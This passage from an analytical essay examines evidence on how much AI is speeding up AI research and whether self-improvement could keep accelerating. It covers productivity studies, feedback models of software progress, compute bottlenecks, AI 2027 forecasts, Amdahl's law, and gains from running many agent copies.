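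METR has also run controlled trials, which should give better evidence. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. A second trial began that August with more developers and newer tools, but METR reports in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data became unreliable because some developers opted out and others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took.

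If the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it, a trial of those who remain will underestimate its effect. The early slowdown is therefore weak evidence about late 2026, when the tools were far better and the developers who relied on them most may have been missing from the data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities in AI R&D are also getting harder to measure with METR's tests.

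### Code, tokens and experiments

Companies can measure some of AI's effect by counting output rather than asking for opinions. The best-known measure is code merged per engineer at Anthropic, which rose eightfold, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, nevertheless concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026).

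The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they would produce at most twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can get further by substituting code for other work, as Kwa assumes, or that much of the additional code is worth less than the old code.

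Kwa's assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old is therefore crucial. A commenter on Kwa's post described a team that can now test product ideas much more easily but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa guesses that doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of about 3.5, roughly a third of the figure given by Cotra, who also works at METR.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that researchers' use of AI agents grew much faster than the number of experiments they ran. Tokens per researcher (the small pieces of text that a model processes) rose 124-fold, but researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relationship was steady, each doubling in tokens went with about 7% more experiments.

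That is evidence against treating AI use as a measure of research. OpenAI itself warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures. The labour uplift could still be large, though. Token use started from a low level, and an agent can use many tokens on a small job. The number of experiments also depends on computing power, and better researchers might run more informative experiments rather than more of them.

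The same caution applies to OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the count measures how long agents run. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday.

OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

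As in commercial software, the work that AI can't speed up limits the total gain. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If that used to take a fifth of a researcher's time and still takes as long, AI can speed up the research at most fivefold, even if agents do everything else instantly.

Anthropic puts the share much lower, saying that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. At 9%, the maximum uplift is about 11, so an uplift of 10 would mean that AI had made nearly everything else almost instantaneous. AI has come close to this in one narrow part of research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

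To go far beyond that ceiling, AI would also have to help choose the direction of the research. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April. These figures suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had chosen badly.

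## Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

Even if AI has already doubled the pace of progress at one company, the pace may not keep rising. Most takeoff forecasts use some version of an equation that weighs AI's growing contribution to research against the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones devised the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. For AI, let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

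*E*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles if effort stays constant.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

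*A*^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β, called the feedback strength, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency adds just enough labour for the next doubling to take the same time.

With β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 that factor is about 0.87, so if the first doubling takes six months, the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months. At r = 0.7 the factor is about 1.23, and the next two take 7.4 and 9.1 months. Software would become about 1,000 times more efficient in just under three years at r = 1.2 and in 15 years at r = 0.7.

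At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years, which is impossible. Ord points out that people who use these models generally expect them to fail before that point. A model can still be useful if it describes a large part of the rise correctly.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on a "compute-centric framework" gave an early formal model of takeoff, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Davidson treated tasks as complements, so the tasks AI couldn't yet do held back the rest. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts instead from the point at which AI does all AI research. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and put r between 1 and 4.

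### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research, so modellers estimate r from the period when people did it. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the equation implies that r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has tripled every year, which gives r = 1.

They also list other estimates of software progress. The table shows the r that each would imply if research effort tripled every year. The last column assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

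| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Time to become 1,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.37 | About 70 years |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.83 | 9 years |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.0 | 5 years |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 11 months |

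A yearly gain of 3.5-fold instead of 2.5-fold brings the date forward by more than five years. Small changes in r matter this much because the same factor applies at every doubling, so a slightly longer second doubling means a much longer tenth. Estimates of past software progress are far too imprecise to rule out either case.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published values of r from several fields. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

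Research effort is just as hard to measure. Tadepalli uses the growth in AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year, and gets r = 1.07. If effort instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same estimate of software progress would give r = 0.84, which implies a slowdown rather than acceleration.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that r is above 1. If AI makes research effort grow twice as fast, efficiency should eventually grow twice as fast at any constant r. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is therefore compatible with an r below 1. In that case, the speedup would fade unless something else kept adding effort. Effort has been growing quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had risen 100-fold in six months.

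### More tasks or more work per chip

The standard model measures all research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip.

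Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to improve fast enough both at getting more work out of each chip and at doing more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each. Both are necessary because the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress if AI doesn't learn to do them, while learning more tasks without getting more work out of each chip forces the company to spread the same chips over more work.

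He uses the time horizon to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to more training computation, he gets a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, far above the required 1. The return for work per chip is only 1.07.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are rough and mostly describe the past. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for speed of efficiency improvement and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

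The estimated return of 3.45 may be less reliable than it looks. It depends on the assumptions that real AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's 96 test tasks, and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. Tadepalli's 95% interval is also wide, from 0.60 to 8.22.

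### The loop before full automation

While people still do part of the research, doubling software efficiency may fall well short of doubling research effort, which would make the loop weaker than r implies. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much weaker using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, as doubling training computation does in Epoch AI's data. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each point makes research about 15% more productive, because 4.5 such gains nearly double research effort.

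Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported this spring is accurate, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. The comparison is rough, because the staff were describing a different model, Mythos Preview.

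Naam cites the same model for his much lower estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak. By the figures above, each point would then raise research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, and all 16 would multiply it by about 1.3 to 1.6. His estimate was defensible on the public evidence in September. It fits the low end of METR's later range, but METR's central estimate implies that AI has more than doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, which would require at least twice the research effort.

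The average over 16 points also doesn't show how the effect of each point has changed. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of them would have added 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect of each point has been growing, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

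A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back even a very large automated workforce. According to one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection in a formula from economics. Let *L* be research labour and *K* computing power, with both equal to 1 today and equally important. The pace of progress is

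(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and *K* stays fixed, the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however much labour AI supplies. The ceiling is 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 but only twice today's pace at ρ = −1. Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing, about −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times.

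Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research. They looked at how companies' use of staff and computing power responded to changes in relative prices, since a company will switch to the cheaper input if it can do the same job. In their baseline version, they found that labour and computing power replace each other easily. When they allowed for experiments getting bigger as the largest models grow, they found almost no substitution, which would put the formula's ceiling at today's pace. They had limited data on wages and research computing power, and their results can't settle which version is right.

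The disagreement therefore comes down to whether progress requires experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Forethought argues that it doesn't. The biggest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an absolute bottleneck but weaker evidence against a partial one, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, who may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

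More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. The input that was assumed to be fixed would then grow too, raising the limit it places on progress. Forethought adds that manufacturing data measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI could also supply researchers who are smarter or think faster.

The formula itself may not be reliable over such a large range. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. A commenter on Forethought's essay noted that the formula also limits how much extra computing power can help a fixed number of researchers. At ρ = −0.5, researchers with only an abacus would have concluded that modern chips could make AI progress at most four times as fast.

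Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that where it falls in this range matters little in the early stages. That seems to slightly understate the difference, which is already large once labour has grown a thousandfold. At that point, the formula gives 32 times today's pace if ρ = 0 and about 10 times if ρ = −0.2. With 100,000 times as much labour, it gives about 316 times and 20 times, respectively. All of these would be drastic accelerations.

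After accounting for the bottleneck, Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance of an intelligence explosion, which it defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year without new hardware. That much progress would take more than ten years if software efficiency tripled each year, so a much smaller acceleration could still be very disruptive.

Computing power for training could also run short. Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones, as the first two rows of the table suggest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until developers also increase the size of their training runs. Software progress measured while training runs were growing would then overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large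 runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If so, automated researchers could look for algorithms that don't depend on larger runs.

### How long an acceleration could last

A self-improvement loop can sustain itself at first and then stall. Suppose AI can improve only the part of the training process that accounts for half the cost. Even if AI reduced that half to nothing, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and they expect it because AI will be better at some parts of model development than others. AI should do best where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster.

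Ord expects the time needed to build each AI generation to reach a minimum eventually. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people, then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. Short-run measurements can't show whether growth will follow this path or keep accelerating, because that depends on conditions they don't cover. Ord also notes that AI progress could be dangerous without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would happen every year.

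If the software loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating, stronger loops may still do so. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which AI also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that includes the industry that produces the chips. These loops would relieve the shortage of computing power, but they would probably be slower, since building a chip factory takes far longer than changing a training program.

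### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates many of these effects together. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then drives an intelligence explosion if the feedback is strong enough. In August 2026, the project also used a simpler calculation to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2028.

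Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027. Starting from a fourfold speed-up instead of a twofold one would have a similar effect. These dates don't depend on r, but they are sensitive to numbers that come largely from people's impressions of their own productivity.

Critics complained that the earlier models behind *AI 2027* looked more rigorous than they were. One objection was to simulations in which each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, any number of doublings fits within 50 months, so the simulation reaches its milestone by then even if that requires tasks that would take a person centuries. The date then depends mostly on the assumed 10%, which a few years of data can't establish.

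One of the forecasters conceded that the growth rates assumed for computing power and algorithms after 2028 had been quick guesses, though changing them would barely affect the median. By August 2026, the group said that its use of time horizons had large weaknesses, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. It had also left out the time needed to retrain models with improved software, and adding this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland thought his own earlier median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the old model's December 2028.

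These corrections mostly suggested that the old model had been too fast. Then METR's report implied a pace to which even the most aggressive version of the new model had given a chance of under 4%. For their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating the SAR:

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
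| Extend the growth in researchers' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising research speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't include further acceleration from automated research, so their dates don't require r to be above 1. That acceleration matters much more for how soon a TED-AI follows. Davidson's simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if the software feedback loop can sustain itself.

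The February date needs particular caution. The group got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate, which was more than 96% of them even in the most aggressive version. Requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well produced later dates, because it implied slower growth from May to November. Keeping only the matching simulations is a sensible correction if the model's equations are right and only its settings were wrong. But if the equations are wrong, those simulations could match the November estimate by chance and still be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had missed that estimate.

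## Speed: what faster thinking gains

Bostrom's emulated brain, running at a million times human speed, would do a millennium of thinking in a working day. Hardware is one reason to take such numbers seriously. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimates that a digital mind's components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Today's AI already runs on chips roughly that fast, but it still thinks nowhere near a million times faster than people, because it needs a huge number of operations for every word it produces.

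### How fast current models are

A language model writes in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. *GPT-6 Astra*, a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's model at 45 to 49 tokens a second, or a little over 2,000 words a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so the model writes about 14 times as fast as a person talks.

Other models are much faster. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on chips made by Cerebras, which published the article. That is about 225 times the speed of speech. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) reports over 1,000 tokens a second for a smaller coding model, also on Cerebras hardware.

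A high token rate doesn't necessarily mean fast thinking, because the number of tokens a task takes can vary enormously. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how long it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis ran the same set of tasks at each one:

| Effort setting | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 6.6 | 52 |
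| High | 48 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 19.2 | 57 |

In the table, the model takes six times as long at maximum effort as at low effort, mostly because it writes five times as many tokens. The token rate barely changes. Extra speed can also improve quality. If the chips ran six times faster, the model could work at maximum effort in the time it now needs for low effort, and its score would rise by 14 points.

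Comparing different models by token rate is even less reliable. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens a second, about one and a half times Astra's rate. But at maximum effort it takes 21.8 minutes per task, slightly longer than Astra, and scores lower, at 49, according to Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 54 at low effort and takes 5.5 minutes per task. Mercury 2, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, writes 939 tokens a second but isn't among the most capable.

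Time per task is a better measure if the models do the task equally well. In coding tests by the web-programming project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable's median run took 5.4 minutes and Opus's took 9.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software. It estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also succeeded more often.

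These figures compare models with one another. Measuring how much faster they are than people requires timing people on the same tasks, and the answer will depend heavily on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 takes 41.8 minutes per task at maximum effort, so it would be over 11 times as fast as an expert who needed eight hours, but only 1.4 times as fast as one who needed an hour. *AI 2027* also defines speed by the time taken to finish a task. Its superhuman coder is 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer because it finishes tasks in a thirtieth of the time, regardless of how fast it writes or thinks.

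### Why speed costs output

An AI company can make a model faster for one user without changing the model, but the same chips then produce less in total. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory. One reading can serve many users at once, so companies process requests in batches. Each extra request still adds some work, so users in a larger batch wait longer for their next token.

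Suppose reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds and each user in the batch adds 0.1 milliseconds. With 100 users, each step takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second and the chips produce 5,000 in total. With 25 users, a step takes 12.5 milliseconds, so each user gets 80 tokens a second but the total falls to 2,000. A single user would get 99 tokens a second, about twice the speed with 100 users, but the chips would produce only about a fiftieth as many tokens in total.

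Anthropic offers its customers this kind of choice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. A copy running continuously at that top speed costs five times as much per hour. The same money would pay for five copies at normal speed, which together would produce twice as much text as the fast copy. These are prices rather than Anthropic's own costs, so they only roughly indicate how much output it gives up to run a copy faster.

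Better hardware can reduce the trade-off. Cerebras builds unusually large chips with a lot of memory next to the processors, so the processors spend less time fetching parameters. This lets GPT-5.6 Sol reach 750 tokens a second, which Er puts at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5. But in August OpenAI was offering this speed only to selected customers.

If an AI company with a fixed number of chips ran every automated researcher at top speed, it could run far fewer of them. The company would do better to save the highest speeds for work that is delaying everything else.

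### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens a project only to the extent that thinking is what takes the time. The standard formula is Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with many processors. If *p* is the share of the original time that speeds up, and *s* is the factor by which it speeds up, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

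If half of a project becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.98 times as fast. If nine tenths of it becomes 100 times as fast, the whole becomes 9.2 times as fast. Even Bostrom's million-fold speedup would only raise these figures to 2 and 10, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on the part that didn't speed up.

In a hypothetical AI research project that takes twelve weeks, the researchers spend eight weeks thinking, writing code and studying results, and four waiting for training runs. A mind 100 times as fast would do the eight weeks of work in a little over half a day but would still wait four weeks for the training runs, so it would finish the project 2.9 times as fast.

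A biologist has to wait longer, because many human cells divide only about once a day in the laboratory. Growing a thousand cells into a million therefore takes around ten days. Suppose a project has six rounds, each with two days of planning and analysis followed by ten days of growth, for a total of 72 days. Thinking 100 times as fast would cut the total to about 60 days, making the project only 1.2 times as fast.

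Projects like these alternate between thinking and waiting, so faster thinking can speed them up by at most a factor of 1 + *t*/*w*, where *t* is the thinking time in each round and *w* is the wait. With two days of thinking and ten of waiting, the limit is 1.2. If a mathematician thinks for an hour and a computer then checks the step in ten seconds, the limit is 361.

### Is *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law?

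The model behind *AI 2027* assumes far larger gains than most of these. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay from April 2025, lists the model's median estimates of how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence without AI's help or more computing power. They would need 3.4 years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 to reach a superintelligent AI researcher, and another 95 to reach full superintelligence. The model fits this work into a few years by assuming that AI speeds up research 5-fold once there is a superhuman coder, 25-fold with a superhuman AI researcher, 250-fold with a superintelligent one, and 2,000-fold with full superintelligence. Dividing each stage by the speed-up at its start shrinks the 117 years to about 1.8.

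By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at human speed, and for a 2,000-fold speed-up the limit is 0.05%. The essay objects that AI development involves many activities, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. If AI is slow to master even a few of them, they will slow the whole process.

*AI 2027* had already answered a simpler version of this objection. It considered a hypothetical AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, saving the other half can at most double the number of experiments. But if each experiment the AI chose were worth five of the old ones, progress would be five times as fast even with no time saved. Amdahl's law correctly describes how long a fixed list of tasks takes, but a better researcher would choose different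 tasks.

That reply is sound, but it relies on better judgement rather than speed. The essay adds that AI will probably be able to carry out experiments long before it can choose them well, and that good choices won't make up for every other bottleneck.

A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdrew the objection in its original form. Greenblatt had pointed out that AI reaches each milestone only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. A SAR has to outperform the best human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work, so by definition no important task stays at human speed because AI is bad at it. The essay's author accepted this but noted that such a demanding milestone might take longer to reach.

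So AI's missing skills are a reason to expect a SAR later, but not to expect little from it once it exists. Waiting for training runs would still limit a SAR, because a run on a given set of chips takes just as long whoever started it. People still disagree about how much progress fast researchers could get from the same chips.

One commenter quoted in the follow-up guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets ten times as much out of computing power as the median one. By the commenter's reasoning, an AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would get 100 times as much from each experiment as that employee does. The tenfold figure is a guess, however, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond the best humans. The essay's author still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but conceded that this might be a failure of intuition.

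### What slower researchers would lose

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other side, by asking how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower. They compare three imaginary companies that can each use the same total amount of computing power:

| Company | Researchers | Ability | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
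| SlowCorp | 800 | None above today's median | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Today's mix | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All world-class | 50 years |

Greenblatt, the main author, thinks NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp should then outpace NormalCorp by at least a similar factor, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely hampered but AutomatedCorp would hardly benefit has to explain why the gains from speed happen to level off at the pace of today's researchers.

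One possible explanation is that people lose much of a one-week project to getting started. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this probably hurts SlowCorp more than the reverse would help AutomatedCorp. They also consider whether AI research might be like a wheat field, which yields far less with a hundredth of the water but not much more with 100 times as much. They doubt that AI research is so closely suited to its current resources, because the computing power it uses grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

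The thought experiment makes large gains plausible, but the figure of 20 is still an intuition, and it combines speed with greater numbers and more talent. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her calculation, making the same staff 50 times as fast would speed up algorithmic progress only about sevenfold. The 50 includes a factor of three for working day and night, so hour for hour, AutomatedCorp's researchers work about 17 times as fast as people do.

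### Reorganising the work

A fast researcher can also redesign a project to reduce waiting. In the twelve-week example, suppose it tests most ideas on small models and saves full-sized runs for the best ones, which cuts the waiting from four weeks to one. The project then takes just under eight days, about one-eleventh of the original twelve weeks. People already test ideas on small models, but someone who thinks 100 times as fast has more reason to do it, because a four-week wait is nearly eight years of thinking time for them.

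Relying on small tests works only if they predict what happens in large models. A researcher who used only small tests would miss improvements that mainly help large models and waste time on ideas that work only in small ones, so some slow experiments on large models would still be needed.

If none of the six rounds in the biology project depends on another's results, the researcher could start them all at once and finish in about ten days, a seventh of the earlier time. This would take six times as much equipment at once, and more labor to run it. If each round depends on the last one's results, the researcher could prepare an experiment for every likely result, but the number of experiments grows quickly. With three possible results per round, the first round would need one experiment, the second three and the sixth 243, for a total of 364 across all six rounds.

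Simulation could remove some waits. An engineer can test a circuit design on a computer before anyone makes the chip, because engineers understand circuits well enough to simulate them accurately. Nobody can yet simulate a whole human cell that well. A fast mind might build a better simulation, but it would need measurements from real cells, and some of those would take days to collect.

### Where speed helps most and least

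Faster thinking should therefore help most with work that consists of long chains of reasoning with quick checks. Pure mathematics is the clearest case, particularly when a computer can verify each step. Much of programming is also like this. If a programmer thinks for an hour between tests that take five minutes, faster thinking can speed up the work at most 13-fold, and faster tests would raise that limit. AI research includes a lot of work like this, but its large training runs reduce the maximum speedup unless researchers can find ways to do without them.

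Faster thinking should help least where each step depends on something slow that nobody can simulate or run in parallel, such as a patient's recovery or a crop's growing season. Waiting for other people can take just as long. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the individuals in them, because much of their problem-solving happens over months or years. If a committee meets once a month to approve experiments, an AI that finishes its proposal in a minute will usually get its answer at the same meeting as if it had taken a week.

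## Numbers: what many AI copies working together gain

An AI company can use the same chips to run one copy of a model faster or several copies at normal speed. The better choice depends on how much the extra copies would achieve. Each copy could attempt the whole problem separately, or the copies could divide the work.

### Separate attempts

Suppose a model has probability *q* of solving a problem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

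1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If *q* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give over 99%. *VerilogMonkey* (2025) reports large gains from repeated attempts at writing code for designing computer chips. With up to 512 attempts per problem, a language model had higher success rates than models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1.

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise a right answer. A computer can check a formal proof, but picking the best of 100 business plans may be as hard as writing a good one. The model also needs some chance of success on each attempt, since extra attempts don't help if *q* is zero.

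A model's average success rate can hide this problem. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where players must work out the rules themselves. Lone agents attempted each game 64 times and won about 0.5% of their attempts. If they had the same chance of winning every game, they would have beaten about 15% of the games with 33 attempts at each. The actual figure was 8%, because most of the wins came in a single game and the agents never won 22 of the 25.

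A model can spend longer improving one answer instead of starting again. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that, in competitive programming, repeatedly checking and revising an answer used tokens more efficiently than making separate attempts, although the separate attempts finished sooner because they ran at the same time. Combining the two worked best, with up to 16 separate attempts, each revised over 16 rounds.

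A single agent can't keep improving its answer forever, though. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents were forced to keep working, their accuracy reached a plateau, partly because they lost some correct answers as the record of their work grew. Past that point, it is better to use extra chips to run more copies than to run one agent for longer.

### Dividing the work

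A common assumption is that the joint output of *N* agents sharing a project grows as *N*^λ, where λ is the same exponent as in the feedback model. At λ = 0.5, 100 agents produce ten times as much as one. At λ = 0.2, 100 agents produce about 2.5 times as much as one, and a million produce about 16 times as much.

There is little direct evidence on λ for AI research. Comparing the growth in OpenAI's experiments with the growth in its token use would put λ at about 0.1, but the true value could be very different because neither is a good measure of research.

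The exponent probably also changes with the size of the team. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how many subtasks had to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of thinking faster, also limited the speedup from adding agents. Teams were hardly any faster than single agents at tasks whose steps had to happen in order.

If any number of agents can share nine tenths of a project but one agent has to do the rest, Amdahl's law implies a λ of 0.72 for ten agents, 0.48 for 100 and 0.17 for a million. Extrapolating from a small team could therefore greatly overstate what a huge team would achieve.

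Today's estimates of λ could instead be too low if people and AI get better at organising large projects, for example if agents find ways to split up work that now has to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of explosive progress need to consider how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once.

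### When teams beat single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The teams differed in whether members could talk to each other and whether one agent coordinated the rest. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so any gain had to come from better organisation. The table gives the range of results across the four kinds.

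| Task | Change in score compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common business tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software problems | −15% to −2% |
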